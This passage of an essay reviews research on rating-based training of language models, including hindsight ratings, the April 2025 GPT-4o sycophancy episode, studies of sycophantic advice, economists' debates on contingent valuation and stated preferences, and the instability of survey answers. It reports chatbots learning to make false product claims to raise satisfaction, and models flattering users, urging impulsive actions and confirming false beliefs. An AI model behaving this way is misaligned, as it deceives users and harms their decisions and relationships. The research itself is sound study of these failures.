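Liang and colleagues score an outcome at −1 if the shopper buys something that fails the requirement, 0 if she buys nothing and 1 if she buys the cheapest product that meets it. Suppose none of the televisions has 8K. One chatbot claims that one does, at the lowest price, and the shopper is 90% sure that this is true, so she expects the purchase to score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Another chatbot tells her the truth, so she buys nothing and gets 0. With a difference of 0.8, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that shoppers will favour the false answer 69% of the time. Once they know the outcome, the false answer is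 worth −1 and the true one still 0, so the prediction falls to 27%.

Liang and colleagues used a language model in place of shoppers and raters to train their chatbots. One version learned from ratings made right after the conversation, and the other from hindsight ratings, made after a simulated outcome. In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while the true value of the shoppers' decisions fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and true value.

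They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each participant chose questions for one of the chatbots, read prepared answers, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could keep the product or return it.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
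|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who had only those would have seen no reason to choose the second chatbot. Immediate ratings correlated with the true value of people's decisions for the second chatbot, but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the first (*p* = 0.47). Immediate ratings may therefore be a fair guide to an honest model but useless for judging one that has learned to raise expectations.

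Nobody in this experiment paid for a television or lived with one. The researchers assigned the requirements, and participants learned the outcome from a single fact on a screen. The experiment shows that people revise their ratings when they learn a decisive fact, but not how they would rate advice after following it in their own lives. A direct test would have people rate advice, act on it for a few weeks, and rate it again. Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes because exposing people to real ones is practically and ethically difficult.

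Shoppers who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating. In hindsight, people can see what followed from the choice they made, but seldom what would have followed from the alternative. If a chatbot had talked a shopper out of a television that met her requirement, she would have left satisfied.

Simulated outcomes also depend on the model that simulates them. Liang and colleagues point out that a chatbot gains nothing by misleading the shopper if the simulation ignores what the chatbot told her, even when the simulation contains errors. That removes an incentive to deceive but doesn't correct the errors. If a model hasn't learned that kidney beans need boiling, it may write the dangerous chilli recipe and then simulate a family enjoying the meal.

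### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI found that what people approved of in its main product, ChatGPT, did not always benefit them. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering people, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

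The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI still described the thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Users may therefore know more about the consequences of a response when they give a thumbs-down because a program crashed than when they give a thumbs-up to a business plan they have only read.

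Before the launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small share of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of responses and how much they used the model. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, but the good results from users persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. The test was unlikely to catch the problem, because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause it.

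OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. The complaints do show that users could quickly recognise sycophancy, though they may have needed to see more than one response. Praise is informative only if the model wouldn't also give it to poor work. Someone told that her business idea is brilliant can't tell from that response whether the model would say the same of a bad idea. She can tell once it has called her next four ideas brilliant too, including one she knows is bad. A rating of a single response can't take those later responses into account.

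OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. It said that OpenAI would now give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This is a better target, but users can be satisfied without having benefited.

### Advice that takes the user's side

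Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how people rate sycophantic advice and how it affects them, in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a quarrel taken from an internet forum, where other users had judged the person who posted it to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

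The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic reply, compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far participants felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

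The replies that people rated more highly left them less willing to apologise or put things right. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received a critical AI reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one.

Participants rated the response in the same sitting as they received it. In the experiment with real quarrels, the whole survey took about 20 minutes, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The experiments therefore measured intentions, and nobody knows how many participants later apologised or were glad they hadn't.

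The participants who felt less inclined to apologise also weren't necessarily all mistaken. In the imagined quarrels, the forum's verdict gave some reason to think they were, but in the real ones nobody had heard the other side, and some participants may have owed no apology. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral reply, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. A tactful reply that gave both people's points of view might have been rated as highly as the flattering one.

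Participants often called the sycophantic model "objective", "fair" or "honest", about as often as other participants described the critical model that way. If they meant it, many of them believed they had received an impartial opinion and were not just enjoying the flattery. That makes their ratings mistaken valuations, like Ben's rating of the landlord letter.

In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who were told it came from an AI gave lower ratings, but the flattery influenced them just as much. So a developer can't assume that a response with a low rating had little effect on the person who read it.

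### Approval and regret in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might weaken users' judgment. They looked for three patterns. In one, the model confirms a user's false belief, for instance that his relatives are conspiring against him. In another, the user leaves moral judgments to the model, such as whether her partner is a bad person. In the third, the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner the model's messages word for word.

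Only 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three patterns.

Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three patterns, users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average.

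Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations with signs of actual harm. The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average where users had judged or acted against their own values. For example, some users in the larger sample had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". These ratings are close to ratings given after advice was followed, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers identified these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give poor ratings.

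The users who had adopted false beliefs are more informative, because their approval stayed above average. In the larger sample, some people with such beliefs had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held those beliefs. They had acted on the model's responses and lived with the results without seeing that anything was wrong. If asked to rate the responses again a month later, they might have given the same thumbs-up.

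These comparisons don't show that the harmful features caused the approval. Users chose whether to leave a rating, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody rated an alternative response. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, and over 95% of its labels fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model at Anthropic, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, favours the same patterns. They wrote 360 prompts that invited these patterns, drew 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring one from larger and larger groups. The share of selected responses that weakened the user's judgment hardly changed as the groups grew. The reward model did not push Claude towards such responses as strongly as the thumbs data would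 suggest, but it did not push it away from them either.

### When an immediate rating is enough

Most of what a reader can get from a ghost story, as from a joke, comes from reading it. Someone who asks for a ghost story to read on a train therefore has little reason to wait before rating it.

Waiting could even make the rating less accurate, because she would be rating her memory of the story. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) asked patients to report their pain minute by minute during a colonoscopy and to judge the whole procedure afterwards. The later judgments depended mostly on the pain at its worst and in the last few minutes, and little on how long the procedure lasted. A reader rating a story after a month may remember a good ending and forget forty dull pages.

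A story can still have later effects. A child may love a bedtime story at eight o'clock and wake up screaming at two.

Training on the ratings has consequences of its own. Suppose readers love a ghost story in which the narrator turns out to have been dead all along, and they rightly rate it highly. If the developer trains the model on those ratings, the model may end every ghost story that way, and after a few of them readers will guess the ending. The readers who rated the first story had no view on whether there should be thousands more like it.

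### What a delay repairs

A later rating is most useful when the user soon sees a result that depended mainly on the response. Someone who followed the dangerous chilli recipe will know by the evening that something was wrong with it. A programmer can run the code before rating it.

Waiting before rating a response can help even when the rater learns nothing new. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that states such as hunger and arousal change what people want. A user who has just quarrelled with her sister may give an angry letter the top rating at night and prefer a milder one the next morning, although she has learned nothing about how her sister would react.

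But acting on advice can also bias the later rating. Kanwal and Tran cite studies in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak. So if a graduate can't decide between two jobs and takes the one a model recommended, she may rate the advice highly just because she followed it.

Luck affects later ratings too. In Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), people rated a doctor's decision to operate more highly when the patient lived than when he died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both cases. A large number of cases can correct for this. If sound advice works for 80% of the people who follow it and poor advice works for 60%, one person's result is weak evidence of which advice they received, but the difference would be easy to see in a thousand results for each.

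That calculation assumes that the people who come back to rate are typical. Sharma and colleagues warn that users who regret following advice may never return to mention it. If disappointed users return half as often as satisfied ones, the poor advice will seem to work for 75% of people instead of 60%.

Harms that build up slowly are harder to catch. Suppose a student uses a model to plan every essay for two years and gets good marks, then finds in an exam that she can't plan one herself. No single response caused this, so it isn't clear which of a hundred ratings she should lower. The loss may not even be a harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who lost the ability to navigate by the stars but gained satellite navigation are no less in control of their lives. Whether the student has lost something important depends on what she will need to do without the model.

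A user's later rating can also leave out the effects on other people. The friend who never received an apology doesn't get to rate the advice, and the user may remain pleased with it for years. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so the user has less reason to think of it when rating. More information wouldn't necessarily help, because if the user learned how hurt her friend was and didn't care, her informed preference would still be for the flattering advice. Informed-preference theories are about what is good for the person who has the preference, so a developer who wants to avoid harming other people has to consider those people separately.

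A developer can avoid some of these limits by comparing groups instead of asking individuals what would have happened otherwise. It could give one model to a random half of the students who agree to take part and another model to the rest, then test at the end of the year how well each group writes without help. The result would show which model had done more for the students' writing, even if both groups were equally satisfied. But the developer would have to decide beforehand that writing without help was worth measuring.

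### Preferences that the model has changed

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems help form people's preferences, so a developer can't treat those preferences as a fixed target. They distinguish several layers of preference, from momentary wants to practical goals, a sense of identity, and general values. A system that satisfies one layer may alter another.

Suppose Maya shows a model a short story every week because she wants to be published. At first she asks for criticism, but the model praises everything. After a year she expects encouragement and finds criticism rude, and she cares less about being published than about having someone who enjoys her work. If a developer now asks her to rate the past year's responses, she will rate them higher than she did at the time. She has seen more of their consequences by now, but the responses have also changed the standard by which she judges them.

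Dewey noticed something similar in families. Babies cry before they want anything in particular, and they learn what to want from how other people respond. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey thought that parents who respond indiscriminately to crying raise spoiled children, whose desires multiply without regard for anyone else. Such a child's satisfaction would be a poor measure of how well the parents had responded, because their responses had shaped what satisfied the child.

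A change in preferences isn't bad in itself. A good editor might also have changed what Maya wanted, by teaching her to enjoy finding the weak paragraph in a draft. If the developer judged every change by her original preferences, it would count some of the best teaching as a failure, but judging by her final preferences would mean approving any change that won her over.

Informed-preference theories offer a way to choose between the two, based on what Maya would want if she knew how her preference had come about, including that the model would have praised almost anything. Under Brandt's test, she might lose her taste for the praise once she knew this. She might also keep it, if she decided that a pleasant hour each week is worth more to her than being published. The theories would then imply that the praise was good for her. Some people will see that as respect for her choice, and others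 as proof that the model had changed her too much for her choice to settle whether the praise was good for her.

Kanwal and Tran want developers to guide such changes so that people's preferences stay coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation, and acceptable to them on reflection. That would give developers a great deal of power over which changes in other people are acceptable. A smaller step would be to give users facts they can't see in a single conversation. If Maya learned that the model had praised 58 of her 60 stories, including two that she had abandoned as hopeless, she could judge how much weight to give its praise.

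## Cost: ratings that commit the rater to nothing

A tenant who sends her landlord a stern letter gives up the chance to open with a friendly one and has to live with his reaction, while a rater who only marks the stern letter as better gives up nothing. Some economists hold that only choices like the tenant's show what a person values.

Murray Rothbard, an American economist of the Austrian school, called this idea "demonstrated preference" in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956). People use their limited means, such as time, money and labour, for the ends they rank highest. If a man spends an hour at a concert rather than a film, he ranked the concert higher. If he spends five dollars on a shirt, he preferred the shirt to anything else he could have done with the money. Rothbard added that a choice shows only part of a person's ranking at one moment, and that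 the ranking may be different tomorrow.

He dismissed questionnaires because people who say which of two bundles of goods they would prefer aren't facing the choice. They may value things differently when they talk about them than when they choose, and they may not tell the truth.

Rothbard's argument connects with Menger's condition of command, under which a thing counts as a good only if people can direct it to a need. Someone with no command of a thing can neither use it nor give it up, so nothing they do can demonstrate how they rank it. A paid rater has no command of the response, which goes to a user or to nobody. The response may still be a good to the user, who can act on it.

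### What a click demonstrates

Rating is an action, so it must demonstrate some preference. A contractor who rates responses for an hour prefers the pay to other uses of the hour. When she clicks on Response A, she shows that she would rather click on A than on B. She may do so because she thinks A is better, because she expects the developer to want A, or because A is nearer the cursor, but none of these reasons is a preference for having Response A.

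The economist Alan Sweezy argued that if a person's desires show only in their actions, then "each individual acts as he desires" means no more than "each individual acts as he acts". Rothbard replied that human action always has a purpose, unlike the motion of a stone, so an observer can infer particular desires from it. Applied to ratings, this reply shows only that the contractor had some purpose in clicking, not which one. Megger (2024) argues that even in economics, Rothbard's principle doesn't support the conclusions that he and his followers drew about welfare, monopoly and public goods.

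Users sometimes make choices that meet Rothbard's standard. A programmer who puts one of two suggested functions into her program has used one and forgone the other, and a developer could record that choice instead of asking for her opinion. The choice would be better evidence of what she wanted, but the function may still be faulty. Likewise, paying for something shows that a person is serious about it but doesn't make the valuation sound. A man who buys a love potion demonstrates a preference with his own money, even though the potion does nothing.

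### What people would pay to save birds

Someone may want a distant coast to stay free of oil without ever meaning to visit it. Economists call this passive-use value. Because no purchase reveals it, they ask about it in surveys, a method called contingent valuation. Respondents read about a programme, such as one to prevent oil spills, and state the most they would pay for it or whether they would vote for it at a given cost in tax. Contingent valuation is the closest precedent for paid rating, because respondents judge something they neither buy nor receive when they answer.

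Large sums can depend on the answers. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, the state paid for a survey which estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Carson (2012), the economist who led the survey, recalls in *Contingent Valuation* that another estimate put the direct loss from cancelled recreation at $4 million.

Exxon paid for research into whether such surveys were accurate. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues recruited people at two shopping malls near Atlanta and told them about ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds die. They then asked how much people would pay to have the ponds covered. Three versions of the questionnaire differed only in how many birds the covers would save each year.

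| Birds saved per year | Mean stated sum | Median stated sum | Answers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 281 |

None of the differences between the versions was statistically significant. The mean offer works out to 4 cents a bird in the first version and about a twentieth of a cent in the last. It seems reasonable to expect people to offer more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, but the offer need not rise proportionally from $80 to $8,000, since people run out of money and may care less about each further bird.

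The wording of the question mattered more than the number of birds. In a second experiment, about oil spills, 34% of people agreed to pay $1,000 when the questionnaire proposed that sum, but only 3% of those asked to name their own figure named one that high.

### The 1993 panel

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys could help set compensation for oil spills. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) called the bird result "very striking". They accepted that people might pay less for additional birds, but found it hard to see how someone with consistent preferences could place a substantial value on the first 2,000 birds and none on the next 198,000.

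They also reported a possible flaw in the study. The questionnaire described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so people may have thought the programmes were much the same.

The panel reviewed a few studies that compared stated sums with real payments. In Norway, people said they would pay significantly more to join an environmental organisation than they paid when they had the chance. In a study of two Montana rivers, more people offered money when the payment was hypothetical than when it was real, but those who offered named similar sums either way. The panel concluded that hypothetical questions tend to overstate what people would pay.

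The panel still concluded that surveys could give estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process" if they met demanding conditions. Interviewers should normally question a random sample of people face to face. They should describe the programme accurately, remind people of alternatives and of other uses for their money, and ask for a yes or no vote at a stated price. People should be able to decline to vote, and those who vote should say why. The panel put the burden of proof on the survey's designers and said it would judge a survey unreliable if the answers did not vary adequately with the scale of the damage.

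Few rating tasks would fully meet this standard. NVIDIA's raters met part of it, since they had to explain their choices and could say that neither response was valid, but raters usually aren't told how much depends on the answer. A developer could adapt the test of scale by asking raters to compare a correct medical answer with one that contains an error. For some raters the error would cause mild nausea, and for others it would be fatal. If both groups mark the correct answer as "slightly better", the scale isn't measuring how much the difference matters.

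### Feelings in dollars

To explain the bird result, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* that the sums people state in these surveys express attitudes rather than economic preferences. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable response to something, whether strong or weak. A person who reads about the ponds may picture one bird covered in oil, feel sorry for it, and choose a sum that seems to match the feeling. The picture is much the same whether the questionnaire mentions 2,000 birds or 200,000.

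If this is right, asking for dollars doesn't turn a liking into a valuation. People can still reach an attitude by careful thought, and a biologist's horror at the ponds may rest on a good understanding of what oil does to birds. The argument is a reason not to read the sum as an amount, but it doesn't show how much thought lay behind it.

### Carson's defence

According to the OECD, the economist Jerry Hausman (not Daniel Hausman, the philosopher discussed earlier) called contingent valuation "hopeless" in 2012. Carson defended it the same year.

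Carson's main argument is that people who think the government might act on a survey have a reason to use their answers to influence what it does. He argues that a yes or no question can then give them the same incentives as a binding vote, but only if they believe that they would have to pay if the programme went ahead, and that their answer won't affect what the government offers them later. He therefore treats answers to a good survey as economic behaviour, although nobody has paid anything.

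He also thinks that critics have bad surveys in mind. He contrasts a good survey with one in which a researcher stops people in a shopping mall and asks what they would pay to save a sea otter. The Alaska questionnaire ran to 39 pages, plus maps, photographs and cards. He points out that leaving passive-use value out of a calculation amounts to setting it at zero.

Researchers still disagree about scale. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, a chapter by Carson, says that practitioners readily concede that a survey can produce answers that don't vary with the quantity on offer, but dispute that this is a general result. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) surveyed people about oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. Their baseline analysis was ambiguous about whether answers varied with the size of the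 spill.

Carson's defence relaxes Rothbard's requirement. People need not pay now, but they must believe their answer could lead to something they would have to pay for. A ChatGPT user who picks between two replies may think her choice will slightly change a model she will use next year, so she has some reason to choose sincerely. But she won't pay more if her favourite wins, so she has no reason to consider how much better it is. A contractor who rates answers about Belgian divorce law may never use the model, and so may lack the user's reason to choose sincerely.

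### An order but no amount

Prices can make it possible to infer from people's choices how much they value something. Suppose a man would buy a shirt at $5 but not at $6. Each decision only ranks the shirt against a sum of money, but together they place its worth to him between $5 and $6. When a rater chooses between two responses, neither has a known value, so the choice shows which one the rater prefers but not by how much.

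*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows how this can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In its example, which uses invented values, two models answer three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one of them, while Model B has better spelling and style on the other two.

| Prompt | Better model | Value of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 |
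| Second prompt | B | 0.2 |
| Third prompt | B | 0.2 |

Counted as choices, B wins by two to one. Counted by value, A is ahead by 99.6.

More ratings of the same kind would not solve the problem. Whitfill and Slocum prove this by imagining two people who agree about which response is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more, so one prefers Model A overall and the other prefers Model B. Because their choices between responses are identical, any training method that uses only those choices must produce the same model for both people, which will be the wrong model for one of them.

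Reward models do produce amounts, since the Bradley-Terry formula gives each response a score, but the formula derives the difference between two scores from how often raters choose each response. The difference therefore reflects how widely raters agree, which is often a poor guide to how much is at stake. Suppose 99% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and 99% prefer correct medical advice to advice that could kill. The difference in scores is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, in both cases. Most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, so nobody can observe the percentage directly.

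### Asking raters what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum tried to collect the missing amounts. They hired five raters, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, to compare over 25,000 pairs of responses from Arena and an Anthropic dataset. For each pair, the raters ranked the responses and stated the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse. The raters said this took about 6% to 10% longer than ordinary rating.

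In one pair, a user asked for some common data structures, and the worse response was only a spreadsheet error message. The stated value of the better response was 6.34. In another pair, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, and one was more formal. The stated value was 0.13 in that case.

To train on these sums, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the Bradley-Terry penalty with a squared error:

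$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i) - w_i\big)^2$$

Here *w* is what the rater would pay to move from response *y* to response *y′*. Training therefore pushes the difference between the two scores towards the stated sum, so an improvement worth 6 counts for far more than one worth 0.1. Each rater's sums were divided by that rater's standard deviation so that raters who habitually named large figures would not dominate.

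In their most direct test, raters compared two models that differed on only three prompts and said which they preferred overall. Training on the sums favoured a model the rater liked at least as well as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO, which uses only the choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% for the sums and 33% for DPO. The same people supplied the sums and the overall verdicts, so the test shows that the two are consistent, but a medical error that a rater missed would be reflected in neither.

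The gains were smaller when Whitfill and Slocum trained a chatbot on the full dataset. It favoured the rater's preferred response 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for DPO. When they gave more weight to pairs with larger stated sums, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. One would expect this pattern if the sums had shifted training towards more important differences, but Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for these figures, and the results varied considerably with one training setting.

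The raters did not have to pay the sums they named. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing research in which real and hypothetical payments did not differ greatly. The NOAA panel worried more about overstatement, but that problem matters less here than it did in court, because if a rater doubles every sum, dividing by the standard deviation removes the exaggeration. Some exaggeration would remain if she overstated some kinds of improvement more than others, for example by naming large sums for anything that sounded like a safety problem.

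The sums may also not measure what a developer needs to know. The instructions asked what the rater would pay to get the better response, and a rater without diabetes might pay very little for correct advice about insulin. Whitfill and Slocum say they mean the developer's preferences, but a developer would want to know what the advice is worth to people who need it. Their checks on the data did not include a test like the one with the birds, so it isn't clear how closely the sums follow the stakes.

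The raters did have some money at risk. They earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for "accuracy as measured by congruence", which seems to mean agreement with other raters. A rater who wanted the bonus had a reason to guess what the others would say. Agreement was about 67% on a small set used to measure it.

### Judges, critics and valuers

Some of the best judges of value give nothing up when they make a valuation, and none of the conditions for a valuation requires them to. An auction house's valuer prices clocks that she will never buy. The doctor who chose a treatment for the lorry driver also made a valuation, though she did not have to take the treatment herself.

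Rothbard could reply that these people have only stated opinions. That is true on his terms, but he was asking how economists can know what people prefer, not whether a person has judged something well. Economists also rely on people who value things without paying for them. For example, Arrow and colleagues suggested that a jury of experts might set standard damages for a few reference spills.

Cost does give people a reason to take care. A valuer who keeps overpricing clocks loses her clients, and a higher court may overturn a careless judge's rulings. Raters seldom face such consequences. If their pay depends on agreeing with other raters, a mistake about housing law doesn't reduce it as long as the others make the same mistake.

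People who don't pay may also be better at comparing than at setting amounts. Kahneman and colleagues extend their argument to jurors who set punitive damages, and note that dollar answers vary more than other measures of the same attitude. Arrow and colleagues heard from market researchers that surveys estimate relative demand better than absolute demand, so they proposed asking people whether they would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than to prevent a reference spill. For some of their data, Whitfill and Slocum similarly set the value of one improvement at 1 and asked raters to value the others relative to it.

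A developer could also make raters give something up without charging them. Whitfill and Slocum mention a fixed budget as an idea for later work. A rater might receive 100 points to divide among twenty comparisons, so that putting 60 on a wiring error would leave only 40 for the other nineteen. She would have to decide which differences mattered most, which she never has to do in ordinary rating. But she can only weigh differences she notices, and if she misses the danger in the chilli recipe, she may put her points on its headings.

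## Stability: whether there is a preference to report

A rater might choose Response A on Monday and Response B on Thursday without having learned anything new. Her first rating would be weak evidence of what she likes, let alone of what she values. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied unstable answers since the 1960s, and their findings give reason to doubt that every rater had a preference before starting the task.

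### Answers without opinions

Interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions about government policy in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Philip Converse reported in "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964) that only about 13 in 20 people took the same side of an issue in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance.

If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have changed less after two years than after four. On one question, whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, the answers had changed about as much after two years as after four. Converse concluded that some people held a firm opinion and the rest were answering more or less at random. Researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude.

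*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri et al., 2026) explains that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. It adds that answers shift dramatically when a survey offers a "don't know" option, which raters who must pick A or B don't have.

Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same pattern, since someone with a steady opinion may struggle to fit it to the available answers. If raters have no opinion, they should be able to skip the comparison, but if they have one and the question is vague, they need a clearer question.

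### Preferences made while answering

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but, when asked to price each one, put a higher price on the riskier bet. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

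One explanation is that people start from the amount they could win when they set a price, but pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose. Slovic argued in "The Construction of Preference" (1995) that people often have no ranking ready to report and instead form one, called a constructed preference, from whatever the question brings to mind.

People can rate responses by choosing between them or by scoring them, and the two methods don't always agree. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked to language models about topics of their choice and scored the responses. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought 530 of them back. Each participant talked with four models side by side, then ranked the four conversations and scored each one on a slider in the same sitting. A participant's ranking and scores put the same model first in 68.8% of trials,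 compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from near ties, because several of the four models were versions of one small model. Someone who finds two conversations almost equally good may rank either first.

A newly formed preference can be as good as an old one. According to Dewey, people make value judgments when habit has failed, so they usually make them on the spot. A patient who has never thought about two treatments may form a sound preference during a consultation, from what the doctor tells her about each. But a rater given two texts and a short guideline may have only the texts' tone and length on which to base a preference.

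### One word, several questions

Raters can also understand a question differently. The political scientist Hakeem Jefferson (2024) found that the usual liberal-to-conservative scale works poorly for Black Americans, because many are unfamiliar with the terms as political scientists use them. Averaging their answers with those of people who use the terms differently combines answers to different questions.

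"Helpful" may work in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that one rater takes it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical enough to act on. Suppose a man writes that his father has just died and asks what to do. The first rater may choose a response that explains death certificates, and the second one that offers condolences. Each would probably make the same choice again next month, so repeating the question would not reveal that they understood "helpful" differently. Like Chloe, who judged the landlord letters for clarity, either may have made a sound valuation of something the developer didn't mean to measure.

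### The same rater, asked again

To find out how consistent raters are, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for people who had rated much the same thing more than once. One was PRISM, whose participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. The other came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

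Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to measure how close in meaning two prompts were. They called a pair of similar items inconsistent if the same person's scores for the two differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Inconsistent share for the median rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

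They then looked for the clearest cases in PRISM, in which one person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, and found 44. In the most striking example, a user wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and one person scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, including all 18 that involved greetings, thanks and the like. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one person gave 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The answer can look balanced or evasive, depending on which reading comes to mind. Four looked like confusion or inattention, such as a score of 91 for a model that had only repeated the user's message. The remaining case looked like a real but unsettled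 opinion.

### What the PRISM figures count

The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the researchers had selected for inconsistency, so it doesn't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The 44 cases also can't show how often people scored identical content consistently. The classification depends on the researchers' judgment. They chose "non-attitude" largely where they could think of no plausible reason to prefer a response, and they acknowledge that others might classify some cases differently.

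Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two responses that the same model had produced to the same message. If the two responses were identical, their scores would meet the test for identical content, even though the participant saw both at once. In one of the published examples, a user thanks the model for its advice, and a reply that mentions investing the user's money gets 100 and 50. That exchange is unlikely to have occurred word for word in two conversations. The user may have moved one slider to the top and left the other near the middle, in which case the gap would reflect the interface more than the user's opinions.

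Ghafouri and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's scores. A gap that large is not unusual. If such differences followed a bell curve around zero, about 32% would exceed one standard deviation whatever caused them, and about 5% would exceed two. In a looser set of PluriHarms pairs, 14.7% exceeded two of the rater's own standard deviations, so very large gaps are more common than on a bell curve.

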